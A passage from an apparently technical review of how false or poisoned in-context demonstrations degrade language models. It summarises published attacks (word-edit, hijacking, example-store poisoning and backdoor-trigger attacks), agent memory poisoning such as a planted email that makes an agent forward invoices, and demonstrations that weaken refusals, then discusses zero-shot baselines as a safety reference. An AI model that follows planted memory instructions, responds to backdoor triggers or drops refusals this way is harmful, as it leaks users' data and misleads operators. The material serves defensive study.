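| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6 | +2.0 | −0.9 to −4.9 |

Only two of the paper's 24 results show its headline gain of "over 10%". The average gain is just under 4%, and the two larger models gained less than 5% at best. Still, masking random heads always lowered accuracy, so the chosen heads do seem to cause some of the harm. The susceptible heads were also fairly general. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 were the same on both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads.

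Susceptible heads resemble false induction heads because both occur late in the network and push the answer towards false evidence. Halawi and colleagues found that correct and false prompts gave similar accuracy in the early layers, while Jiao and colleagues found heads there that already respond strongly to the false demonstration. Both findings can be true, because a head can change the hidden state long before the change shows up in the answer. Jiao and colleagues also found that masking the vulnerability heads made the top susceptible heads less sensitive to the false demonstration, so the late heads' harmful effect seems to depend partly on the earlier heads.

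Stopping at a middle layer would probably not help on tasks that a model can learn only from the demonstrations. GPT-J had already learned something about what a favourable review looks like, so its middle layers could give a decent answer despite the false labels. But a model can learn what "zandolex" means only from the demonstrations, so its middle layers would not hold a better answer.

### Prompt length and the random-text control

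Adding demonstrations with false labels also makes the prompt much longer, and both the labels and the length change a model's hidden states. Ovcharov (2026) argues in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* that researchers have mistaken some of the effect of length for an effect of content. He challenges the "distortion hypothesis", the idea that demonstrations harm a model by moving its hidden states away from the right answer, and that a larger move does more harm.

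Ovcharov measured this move, or shift, as the cosine distance between two hidden states at the point where the model gives its answer. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. He then replaced the demonstrations with random tokens of the same total length and measured the shift again. The difference between the two is the "content delta":

$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \text{shift}_{\text{demonstrations}} - \text{shift}_{\text{random text}}$$

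He tested 12 open models on two seven-class tasks: classifying Ukrainian-language news by topic and predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. Ten models gave usable answers. The last column of the table is the random-text shift divided by the total.

| Model | News accuracy, zero-shot → few-shot (%) | Total shift | Random-text shift | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 33.3 → 56.9 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14% |
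| Mistral 7B | 6.9 → 54.4 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 → 75.0 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 → 59.3 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 → 55.9 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79% |

The total shift barely predicted whether demonstrations helped on the news task (correlation of 0.20). The content delta was a better predictor, but contrary to the distortion hypothesis, models with a larger content delta gained more (rank correlation of 0.65, p = 0.043). Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that did worse on both tasks, had the smallest content delta of the ten.

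This evidence is thin. With ten models, the p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and without Granite the correlation drops to 0.50, which is not significant for nine models. On the court cases, the correlation was 0.59, with a p-value of 0.074. The gains are also hard to interpret. Mistral 7B's zero-shot accuracy of 6.9% is about half of what guessing would give on seven topics, so its gain of 47.5 points may largely reflect learning how to format an answer.

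By Ovcharov's own figures, length accounts for a median of about 22% of the shift across the 12 models. His claim of 40 to 79% holds for only three of them. Qwen3 14B also did slightly worse with demonstrations on the court cases, but its random-text share on the news task was 16%. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 32B had lower content deltas than Qwen3 14B, which contradicts his statement that the two models that lost accuracy had the lowest content deltas among the transformers with usable answers.

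Cosine distances also don't add up like lengths along a line. If random text pushes a hidden state in one direction and real demonstrations push it in quite another, subtracting the two distances won't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Random tokens are strange input too. Ovcharov accepts that they differ from real demonstrations in more than length, and suggests shuffled demonstrations and wrong labels as finer controls.

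The losses under study are small, and none is statistically significant. With demonstrations, Llama 3.3 70B got five fewer of 204 news questions right and two fewer of 196 court cases. Qwen3 14B got one fewer court case right.

To test for a causal effect, Ovcharov blocked attention from the last token to the demonstrations in Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy on the news task rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, which is seven more correct answers than without the block and two more than zero-shot. He ran this test only on this model, in a version compressed to 4-bit numbers, and he notes that the compression might be responsible for the result. The block as he describes it was also incomplete, because the other tokens of the question could still attend to the demonstrations and pass information to the last one.

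If the result holds, it suggests that the content of the demonstrations caused the harm, as Ovcharov concludes, because the blocked prompt was as long as before. That content would then have harmed the model with the smallest content delta, so we can infer little from the size of a shift about whether it helps or hurts.

Ovcharov did not test false labels, so his results aren't evidence against false induction heads. Halawi and colleagues also compared correct and false demonstrations in otherwise similar prompts, so prompt length can't explain the difference. Controlling for length matters more in comparisons with zero-shot performance.

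## How attackers can tamper with demonstrations and what damage has been measured

In most experiments so far, researchers made labels wrong at random or by a fixed rule. An attacker can instead search for the change that does the most damage. Four attacks published in 2023 and 2024 sharply lowered accuracy, or gave the attacker control over certain answers, without changing any labels.

### Who can change the demonstrations

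A developer may write a few demonstrations into a fixed prompt template, which the software adds to every question. To tamper with them, an attacker needs access to the developer's code or settings, which a dishonest employee or supplier might have. Users usually don't see the template, and a change to it affects every answer the system gives.

Other systems retrieve the best matches for each question from a large store of examples at run time. An attacker can tamper with existing demonstrations if they can edit the store, or inject new ones if they can contribute to it. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who alters stored reviews of one brand. A supervisor who tested the system on other brands would probably find nothing wrong.

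Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or web search, can write their own demonstrations. Many save records of past tasks and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. A record that pairs a task with the action taken works as a demonstration, even if no person has checked it.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by whether they control the training data, the queries, the model itself, or the resources that the model reads at run time. NIST uses "data poisoning" to mean tampering with training data, but researchers who study demonstrations use "poisoning" for changes to the prompt. These changes fit better under control of run-time resources, which NIST links to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in documents or web pages that a model will read. The fit is imperfect because a poisoned demonstration can be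 an ordinary-looking example that the model imitates, with no instruction in it.

### Honest error and attack

People who mean no harm can also supply bad demonstrations. The nurse in the triage example from Wynn and colleagues was short of time. The researchers also describe a biased clinician who leaves out or skews details about a patient, and mention tasks that the user has specified badly. They warn that the system's designer could easily miss such errors.

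If an attacker planted the nurse's mistake, the prompt and the model's answer would be the same. The nurse doesn't know which mistakes would mislead the model most, so experiments with random labels or one corrupted demonstration give a rough idea of the harm from such accidents. But an attacker can try many changes and keep the most harmful one, so an average over random errors underestimates the damage an attack can do.

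The attacks below also need a different remedy. A colleague who checked the labels would probably catch the nurse's mistake but would miss all four attacks.

### Four attacks that keep the labels

The earliest of the four attacks is advICL, from *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to force one chosen answer whatever the question. ICLPoison is the attack by He and colleagues. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents ICLAttack, which plants a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears.

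| Attack | Change to the demonstrations | What the attacker needs | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| advICL | Small edits to words and letters | The model's output scores and, in the main version, the test question and its right answer | LLaMA-7B on film reviews: 92.2% → 40.2% |
| Hijacking | A few tokens added to each one | Full access to the model | Llama-3.1-8B on negative reviews: 81.0% → 0% |
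| ICLPoison | Up to five words, characters or tokens changed or added in each one | Part of the example store, and an open model to work with | GPT-4 on five datasets: average loss of about 10 points |
| ICLAttack | A trigger in some of them | Control of the prompt in the deployed system | OPT models: 95.0% of targeted inputs misclassified |

The accuracy figures in the table show how far tampered demonstrations lower accuracy compared with clean ones. Whether accuracy also falls below the zero-shot baseline has to be inferred separately for each attack. The models attacked are also old, and the strongest was GPT-4, so the results are poor estimates of how a 2026 model would behave.

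#### advICL

With eight tampered demonstrations, LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 1.8% on a topic task and from 61.8% to 0% on the two-label task RTE. These are worst cases, because in the main version of the attack, the attacker tunes the demonstrations separately for each question and stops once the model gets it wrong. The 0% on RTE doesn't mean that any single prompt made every answer wrong.

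It is also below any plausible zero-shot score, but that comparison would be unfair, because an attacker who could search through small edits to a zero-shot instruction for each question might also lower the zero-shot score a good deal.

A second version of advICL is closer to a realistic threat. It tunes one set of demonstrations on a small sample of questions, then uses that set on questions the attacker has never seen. On the topic task, up to 72% of previously correct answers became wrong.

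Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make a model less robust. On the topic task, the attack overturned 59% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers with one demonstration and 98% with eight. But the limit on edits applies to each demonstration separately, so using eight lets the attacker change about eight times as much text, which may explain some of the trend.

The edits were hard to spot. Human annotators rated 88% to 96% of the successfully attacked prompts as coherent, grammatical and fluent.

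#### Hijacking

Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker published the model and can use its internal calculations to find the most effective additions. With eight demonstrations, the attack made Llama-3.1-8B label every SST-2 review positive, which raised accuracy on positive reviews from 97.4% to 100% and lowered accuracy on negative ones from 81.0% to 0%.

On a balanced set of reviews, this gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Zhou and colleagues compare this with the accuracy from clean demonstrations. It is almost certainly below zero-shot accuracy too, because Qiu and colleagues measured 98.2% zero-shot for Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2 reviews, though with a different prompt. The result is similar to what Liu found with prompts in which every demonstration had the same label, but here the labels were correct and mixed.

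The attack was far weaker with two demonstrations, lowering accuracy on negative reviews only from 86.0% to 73.4%. An attack built on the same software as advICL also had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the model's average accuracy over the two classes from 89.2% to 84.7% with eight demonstrations. So advICL's results on older models may overstate the threat from simple word edits, at least when one set of demonstrations has to work on many questions.

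This threat model is somewhat unrealistic. A malicious publisher with full access could change the model's weights directly, which NIST lists as a separate attack, and would have little need to tamper with demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues call the added tokens imperceptible but also describe them as semantically incongruous, so a person who read the prompt might well notice them.

Adding clean demonstrations restored some of the lost accuracy. In one test on OPT-6.7B, the attack lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 93.8% to 2.0%, and placing clean demonstrations before the tampered ones raised it to 56.0%. Good examples also partly cancel bad ones in the Bayesian account.

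#### ICLPoison

In ICLPoison, He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows much less than Zhou and colleagues' publisher. This attacker can access part of the example store but doesn't know the model, the test questions, the template or the number of demonstrations. The attacker uses an open model as a stand-in and looks for small edits that change the stand-in's hidden states as much as possible at every layer. The stand-in was Llama-2-7B for the tests on GPT-4.

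He et al. report a performance loss of about 10% for GPT-4. Their detailed results support that figure as an average, but some of the losses are larger. The table shows the strongest of the three kinds of edit for each dataset.

| GPT-4 accuracy (%) | Clean | Random labels | Strongest attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 85.8 | 82.1 | 69.6 | 16.2 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 13.6 |
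| Emotions in tweets | 84.9 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 6.8 |
| Sentiment of poems | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 15.7 |
| News topics | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.1 | 7.3 |

The average loss across all three kinds of edit and all five datasets is 10.3 points, and the largest is 16.2. Character edits did the least damage on average and on three of the five datasets, although He et al. describe GPT-4 as particularly susceptible to them.

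For these main results, the researchers poisoned every example in the store. They also tested smaller shares on Llama-2-7B with SST-2, where poisoning 10% of the examples lowered accuracy by over 7% and poisoning 20% lowered it by 15%. Each prompt contained five randomly drawn examples, so with 10% poisoned, about 41% of prompts would contain at least one poisoned example. If the losses are in percentage points and the other prompts were unaffected, accuracy on the affected prompts fell by about 17 points. Jiao and colleagues measured a similar drop of 16 points for one false demonstration on quite different tasks.

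Selecting demonstrations by similarity might carry more or less risk of poisoning than selecting them at random. Poisoned examples about one brand would seldom appear in prompts about anything else, but they could make up most of the demonstrations in a prompt about that brand.

The open models lost far more accuracy than GPT-4. Llama-2-7B fell from 88.6% to 18.5% on SST-2, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The demonstrations still had correct labels, so there was no reversed rule for the model to learn. A more likely explanation is that many of its replies were not valid labels, which was possible because He and colleagues let the models generate text freely. Operators would probably notice a system that produces gibberish instead of labels.

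The prompt template also makes it hard to tell whether accuracy fell below zero-shot. It consisted of an input, an arrow and a label, with no instruction. Without demonstrations, a model would see only a review followed by an arrow and would have to guess what to write, so its zero-shot score on that prompt would mean little.

He and colleagues tried two defences, and both were weaker against replaced words than against added tokens. When GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned reviews before Llama-2-7B read them, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 80.2% for added tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% for replaced words. Paraphrasing tends to drop text that doesn't belong, but a synonym still reads like part of the sentence. The other defence, filtering out improbable text, was weaker because examples poisoned with replaced words looked only slightly less natural than clean ones.

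#### ICLAttack

The backdoor attack assumes that the attacker controls the whole deployment, including the demonstrations, while users only submit questions. The trigger is in the user's input in one version and is the prompt's format in the other, which means the attacker doesn't have to alter the user's text.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues report each model's accuracy on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy) and its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present. On SST-2, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model had an attack success rate of 99.8% with poisoned demonstrations. Its clean accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 91.2% with unpoisoned demonstrations. Falcon-40B had an attack success rate of 93.5%, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

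An attack's success rate has to be compared with how often the model would have chosen the target class anyway. The comparison matters little on SST-2, where ordinary errors were rare. On OLID, a dataset of offensive language, many success rates were 100%, but clean accuracy was only about 73%, so ordinary errors could account for much more of the result.

On inputs without the trigger, ICLAttack usually barely lowers accuracy compared with clean few-shot prompting, with exceptions such as a 7.8-point drop for GPT-Neo 2.7B on news topics. On inputs with the trigger, accuracy on the targeted classes is close to zero, which would be below almost any zero-shot baseline.

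### Poisoned memories in agents

More recent work focuses on agents. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes memory attacks in two stages. The agent must first retrieve the malicious record, and the record must then change the agent's action through in-context learning. A poisoned memory is therefore a kind of injected demonstration, at least when it stores a task with the action that followed.

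However, many of the memories that agents store are facts, summaries or users' preferences rather than demonstrations, and an attacker can plant an instruction among them. Studies of memory poisoning therefore provide more evidence about whether agents trust what they retrieve than about whether they imitate false examples.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* assumes that only a small share of the records is malicious. Even a small share could mislead an agent, because the agent reads only the few records that best match its task. Ten malicious records among 10,000 are only 0.1% of the memory, but they could be most of what the agent retrieves for a task they closely resemble.

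*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that attackers have direct access to an agent or its memory, which would require the user's credentials. Attackers may not need this access, because they can put false content where the agent's tools will find it, such as on a web page, and let the agent save it to memory as part of its normal work.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its prompt. If the agent saves a record of each leak, it also creates new examples of the same behaviour.

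MemoryDojo tests this with 155 sequences of tasks in four settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker adds text to one result from a tool, once, and does nothing afterwards. The benchmark then measures whether the agent stores the text, retrieves it and acts on it in later sessions. Two measures describe the damage:

$$\text{behavioural reach} = \frac{\text{runs where the agent later meets the attacker's goal at least once}}{\text{all runs}}$$

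$$\text{task-level reach} = \frac{\text{later tasks on which the agent meets the attacker's goal}}{\text{all later tasks}}$$

Suppose an agent has ten runs with ten later tasks each, and it leaks one invoice in each of six runs. Behavioural reach is 60%, but task-level reach is 6%.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with agents based on recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. All five were susceptible, though the effects varied widely. Tailoring the planted text to the memory system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

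*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measures how often agents retrieve a poisoned memory separately from how often they use it once retrieved. When the retrieved memory was relevant to the task, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 60% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested, and agents running Gemini 3.1 used it in 89%.

The full attack succeeded less often, and its success rate varied more, because the agent might never retrieve the memory. In one set-up, the rate ranged from 3% to 66% across models when the agent's task was related to the attacker's goal, and from 0% to 5% when it was not. The researchers also reproduced some of the successful attacks by hand on the public websites of deployed assistants.

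These studies measure how often an agent did what the attacker wanted. They don't show that accuracy fell below zero-shot or clean few-shot performance.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which content can enter an agent's memory and six classes of attack. It finds that agents built to save and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning.

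The security organisation OWASP now lists the problem as a separate risk, "Memory & Context Poisoning", in the 2026 edition of its top 10, as summarised in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. A co-lead of that entry explains in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the core issue is an agent that carries untrusted input forward.

### Weaker refusals

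Demonstrations can also weaken a model's refusals. If a prompt shows an assistant answering requests it should have refused, some models become more likely to answer another such request.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, asked what happens when the prompt also contains benign examples, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request. A model might treat every helpful answer as a reason to comply, or it might take the benign examples as a sign that it should behave normally. They fitted the following equation to the results for each of four models:

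$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b + 1)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model answers a request it should refuse, $N_b$ is the number of benign examples, and $N_h$ is the number of examples of wrongly answered requests. A negative $\beta_2$ means benign examples make the model safer.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Effect of 31 benign examples on the odds of complying |
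|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | falls by about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | falls by about 46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | no significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | rises by about 12% |

The values in the last column come from the fitted equation. GPT-OSS-20B resisted well overall, so a 12% rise in its odds is a small change. But the direction of the effect varies between models, so adding harmless examples to a prompt isn't a dependable defence for all of them.

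Training seems to explain part of the variation. Benign examples made an earlier version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good replies, more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect disappeared after further training on people's preferences between pairs of replies. Dai and Patel compared different mixtures of demonstrations, so these coefficients measure the effect of adding benign examples to a prompt, not how far refusals fell below their zero-shot rate.

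### Harms that accuracy captures and misses

Accuracy falls when an attack spoils many ordinary answers. If someone poisoned a whole example store, as in ICLPoison, an operator who regularly tested the system on labelled questions would see the drop, as long as the tests drew their demonstrations from that store. Accuracy would also drop if the model began to call every review positive, but the operator would only see this if the test included enough negative reviews.

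The same test could miss a backdoor. If one input in 1,000 contained ICLAttack's trigger and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model misclassified every such input, its overall accuracy on SST-2 would be 91.18%, slightly above the 91.16% it scored with clean demonstrations. The gap between its accuracy with demonstrations and its zero-shot accuracy would also barely change.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If a model copies the nurse's error and marks a non-urgent patient as urgent, it wastes staff time and may delay care for others. The opposite mistake could leave a seriously ill patient waiting. A measure could give the second error more weight, but someone would have to choose the weights in advance.

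Some attacks cause harm without making the model answer the user's question incorrectly. An agent can complete its task and also forward an invoice to a thief, which is why MemoryDojo scores task success and the attacker's success separately. A model that correctly answers a dangerous request has also failed, but only a measure of refusals would show it. A statistical guarantee about average accuracy would miss both harms, and an attacker could break its assumption that future prompts resemble the calibration set.

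## Why zero-shot performance is used as the reference for safe behaviour

Any limit on the harm from demonstrations needs a reference point. Wynn and colleagues propose the model's zero-shot performance. If the demonstrations would make the model perform worse than that, the system should behave as if it had never seen them.

### The case for the baseline

Wynn and colleagues argue that zero-shot performance is often strong, more predictable than performance with whatever context a user supplies, and closer to what the developer tested before release.

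Zero-shot performance depends on the model and the task. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfect on film reviews, but GPT-J did badly on financial news. When zero-shot performance is already high, demonstrations can improve it only slightly but can lower it a lot.

The argument from predictability is more general. A developer can test one fixed instruction on thousands of questions, but nobody can test every prompt that users might assemble. Five examples from a store of 1,000 can be selected and ordered in about 990 trillion ways, and changing the order alone can change the model's answers. The argument from testing is weaker because developers often test models with demonstrations too.

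The zero-shot answer is always available, because getting it takes only one extra, shorter run of the same model without the demonstrations. Tampered demonstrations also can't affect it, because they aren't in the prompt. This holds even for ICLAttack when the user's question contains the trigger, since the poisoned demonstrations that gave the trigger its meaning are gone. An attacker who can edit the instruction or the question can still do harm, though.

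Wynn and colleagues also tried the zero-shot baseline on questions that come with a passage of text, using T5-Large, a small model from 2020. In one setting, the zero-shot answer was better than the answer with the passage on about 20% of questions with misleading passages and 2.5% of those with helpful ones. So removing a misleading passage often didn't help, probably because a small model can seldom answer such questions without a passage. The figures are rough because the dataset has no right answers for the misleading cases, so the researchers used GPT-5 to write the missing answers.

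### The same standard in earlier research

Other fields of machine learning had already compared performance with and without some extra source of information. In transfer learning, the extra information is data from a related task. For example, photographs of house numbers might help a program learn to read handwritten digits. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) uses "negative transfer" for cases where the added data lower performance on the task of interest. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define a gap to measure it:

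$$\text{negative transfer gap} = R(A(S,T)) - R(A(\varnothing,T))$$

$R$ is the risk on the target task, $A$ is the learning algorithm, $S$ is the data from the other task and $T$ is the data from the target task. A positive gap means harm. This sign is the reverse of the zero-shot gap's because risk measures losses instead of correct answers. The algorithm has to be the same in both terms, or the difference might come from a better algorithm instead of the data, just as a change of instruction can distort the zero-shot gap.

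Wang, Dai and colleagues also point out that harm depends on the baseline. An algorithm with no labelled target data starts from a weak baseline, so added data can hardly make it worse, while one with plenty of target data is easier to harm. Similarly, permuted labels helped the smallest Gemma model and harmed the largest. The gap from zero-shot performance measures harm but does not guarantee any level of performance.

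Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, does have guarantees. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) describes the obvious baseline as throwing away the unlabelled data, which is much like discarding the context. In *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, Li and Zhou (2011) use this baseline for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest margin they can find.

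Their method finds several plausible boundaries between the classes, each of which implies a set of labels for the unlabelled cases. It then chooses the labels $y$ that do best in the worst case:

$$\max_{y}\; \min_{\hat{y} \in M}\; \big[\text{repaired}(y, \hat{y}) - \lambda\, \text{spoiled}(y, \hat{y})\big]$$

$M$ is the set of candidate labellings. If $\hat{y}$ were the true labelling, "repaired" would count the ordinary SVM's mistakes that $y$ corrects, and "spoiled" would count its right answers that $y$ gets wrong. Keeping the SVM's labels scores zero against every candidate, so the best choice can't score below zero against any of them. If the true labelling is among the candidates and $\lambda$ is at least 1, the method repairs at least as many cases as it spoils, so its accuracy on the unlabelled cases is never below the SVM's.

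Li and Zhou admit that the true labelling is often not among the candidates. Still, in one set of tests with 100 labelled examples, their method was never significantly worse than the SVM, while an ordinary semi-supervised SVM was significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

Without such an assumption, it can be impossible to guarantee that a method never does worse than its baseline. *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2016) proves this for linear classifiers and a common class of loss functions, including the one used in logistic regression. If a method changes the classifier at all, each unlabelled case has a possible label under which the change doesn't help. If those labels are the true ones, the method does worse than its baseline.

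Similarly, when demonstrations change an answer from "Positive" to "Negative", the review might be positive, making the new answer wrong. Without further assumptions, there is therefore no guarantee that a system that ever lets its context change an answer will do at least as well as the zero-shot baseline on every question. Wynn and colleagues instead limit the average loss relative to the baseline.

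Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards, has a standard that also allows for some error. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, consider fields such as crop management, where a bad policy could do damage for years before anyone noticed. They train a new policy only from records of past decisions and compare it with the policy that made those decisions. With probability at least $1-\delta$:

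$$\rho(\text{new policy}) \geq \rho(\text{old policy}) - \zeta$$

Here $\rho$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and $\zeta$ is a margin of error. If the records contain too few examples of an action in some situation, the new policy copies the old policy's probability of taking that action. Requiring more examples makes the new policy safer but leaves it less room to improve.

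Laroche and colleagues assume access to the old policy. Sometimes people made the decisions without writing down their rule, so *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates it from records of those decisions. This problem doesn't arise with a language model, because anyone who can run it can produce its zero-shot answers.

Researchers apply the same idea to documents retrieved to help a model answer. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) measures a "no-degradation rate", the share of tests in which the answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without them. All 11 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored above 75%. With this rate, unlike an average, improved answers can't offset worse ones. But as Cao and colleagues acknowledge,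 a model that is always wrong could get a perfect score. If answers are marked either right or wrong, a model that answers only 40% of questions correctly without documents can't score below 60%, because documents can't worsen an answer that was already wrong.

### When the baseline is wrong or biased

It would be misleading to call all zero-shot behaviour safe, because a zero-shot answer can be wrong, biased or dangerous. Even without demonstrations, GPT-3 favoured common words, and a model may comply with a dangerous request.

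The zero-shot baseline is meant only to separate harm caused by the context from faults the model already had. The developer can find and fix existing faults before release, but can't check every user's examples in advance. The baseline is less suitable when the demonstrations are meant to correct a fault. If a clinic supplies examples because the model keeps underrating one group's symptoms, a return to zero-shot behaviour brings the bias back.

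A poor instruction lowers the zero-shot baseline, so a developer could write a vague one and then report that no demonstrations did harm. To prevent this, the developer should choose the instruction using separate data, fix it before the comparison and use the same one in the deployed system. Reporting the baseline for several reasonable wordings would also show how much the result depends on the wording.

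### Memorised test data

Zero-shot scores on public datasets may be too high because the model saw the datasets in training. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested 12 models, up to GPT-3.5, on 16 classification datasets, comparing datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. On the older datasets, the models were significantly more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common label, both zero-shot and few-shot. On newer datasets with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat this baseline by a significant margin.

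The newer datasets don't seem to be harder, since the accuracy of models trained specifically for each task showed no trend with the year of release. Many experiments on false demonstrations used SST-2, one of the older datasets, released in 2013.

Li and Flanigan's search of training data gives less consistent evidence. They found eight SST-2 examples in the data used to train Alpaca from LLaMA, and Alpaca did 14.6% better than LLaMA on SST-2. But it did 24.2% better on another dataset for which they found no examples. They may have missed some, or the extra training may have helped for other reasons.

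Memorisation can raise scores both with and without demonstrations, so its effect on the gap between them is hard to predict. When it mainly raises the zero-shot score, as Wynn and colleagues believe happened on their datasets, even good demonstrations look useless. A company might then discard demonstrations that would have helped with its own data, which the model has not memorised.

Wynn and colleagues report that their arbitrary labels reduced the effect, but such labels probably can't remove it completely, because a model that has memorised a review as positive can still map "positive" to its new label. In deployment, a better remedy is to measure the baseline on the operator's own recent cases, which the model is unlikely to have seen.

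### Tasks that need context

Some tasks are impossible without context. For example, a company may sort complaints by private rules that no model has read, so a zero-shot answer would be little more than a guess. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 such tasks, built from material such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks with the material in its prompt. In a separate test without the material, the success rate was below 1%.

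Almost any context would count as safe against a baseline that low. An attacker could alter the manual until the model solved only 5% of the tasks, and the model would still do better than zero-shot. Some CL-bench tasks also deliberately change familiar facts or definitions, so a model that ignored the context would confidently give the familiar answer, which is wrong for those tasks.

The company's rules can go in the instruction and count as part of the zero-shot prompt. Most deployed systems already have a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, so "no context" can't mean an empty prompt. A sensible definition of zero-shot would keep everything the operator wrote and checked, and exclude demonstrations, retrieved documents and memories from elsewhere. Wynn and colleagues' zero-shot prompts fit this definition.

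Under this definition, the baseline is only as trustworthy as the system prompt, since a dishonest employee who can edit the prompt can also change the baseline. The definition also leaves unclear how to treat earlier messages in a conversation. If a user asks "What about the second one?", those messages are unchecked context, but the question makes no sense without them.

### Other reference points

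Zero-shot performance isn't the only possible reference. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 100 patient messages into urgent and non-urgent, and wants no more than 15 errors. The model gets 70 right zero-shot and 90 right with demonstrations that senior staff have checked. It gets 78 right with a careless set of demonstrations from a nurse, and 55 right with a poisoned set from an attacker.

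| Reference point (invented figures) | Right answers required | Careless set: 78 right | Poisoned set: 55 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot performance | 70 | passes | fails |
| Full model on the same prompt | 78 or 55 | passes | passes |
| Trusted demonstrations | 90 | fails | fails |
| Absolute error limit | 85 | fails | fails |

Researchers who use early exit to save computation often compare the early-exit answer with the full model's answer to the same prompt. This reference needs no labels and suits their goal of a faster model that gives the same answers. It can't be used to detect harmful demonstrations, because the full model's prompt contains them too.

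Trusted demonstrations set a higher standard than zero-shot performance, but someone has to write and check them. An operator who has a good set could often use it directly and ignore the user's demonstrations. Even a checked set can be a poor reference, since correct demonstrations of the wrong kind can push a model below its zero-shot performance.

An absolute limit is closest to what patients need, but the model may be unable to meet it. If no available prompt gives 85 right answers, the hospital can't meet its limit by adjusting how much the model relies on its context. A system can always meet the zero-shot standard by ignoring every demonstration. For a stronger model, though, the absolute limit might be more lenient. A model that got 97 messages right zero-shot and 88 with the nurse's examples would meet the hospital's limit even though the examples made it clearly worse.

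The hospital could also let the model abstain and pass difficult messages to a person. Suppose it abstains on 30 messages and gets 66 of the other 70 right. It makes 4 errors, well within the limit, but gives fewer right answers than the 70 it gave zero-shot. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether staff have time to read the 30 messages. If they don't, an urgent patient may wait as long as if the model had made a mistake.

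### What the baseline can certify

A system that stays close to its zero-shot baseline has shown that context doesn't make it much worse on average, by whatever measure of loss its operator chose. To learn how often it will be wrong, the operator also has to measure the baseline itself:

$$\text{error rate with context} = \text{zero-shot error rate} + \text{error rate added by context}$$

In the hospital, the model's zero-shot error rate is 30%. If a method guarantees that context adds no more than 5 percentage points on average, the average error rate with context is at most 35%. This usefully limits the harm from careless or malicious examples, but the hospital can accept at most 15%, so it still shouldn't let the model sort these messages by itself.

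## Using early exit and risk control to hold a model near its baseline

Wynn and colleagues propose a system that limits how far context can raise a model's error rate above its zero-shot level. The system can take its answer from a middle layer, before false demonstrations have had their full effect, or it can ignore the demonstrations and answer zero-shot. The choice depends on the model's confidence, and the operator uses a statistical test to set the confidence required.

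### Answering early or without the context

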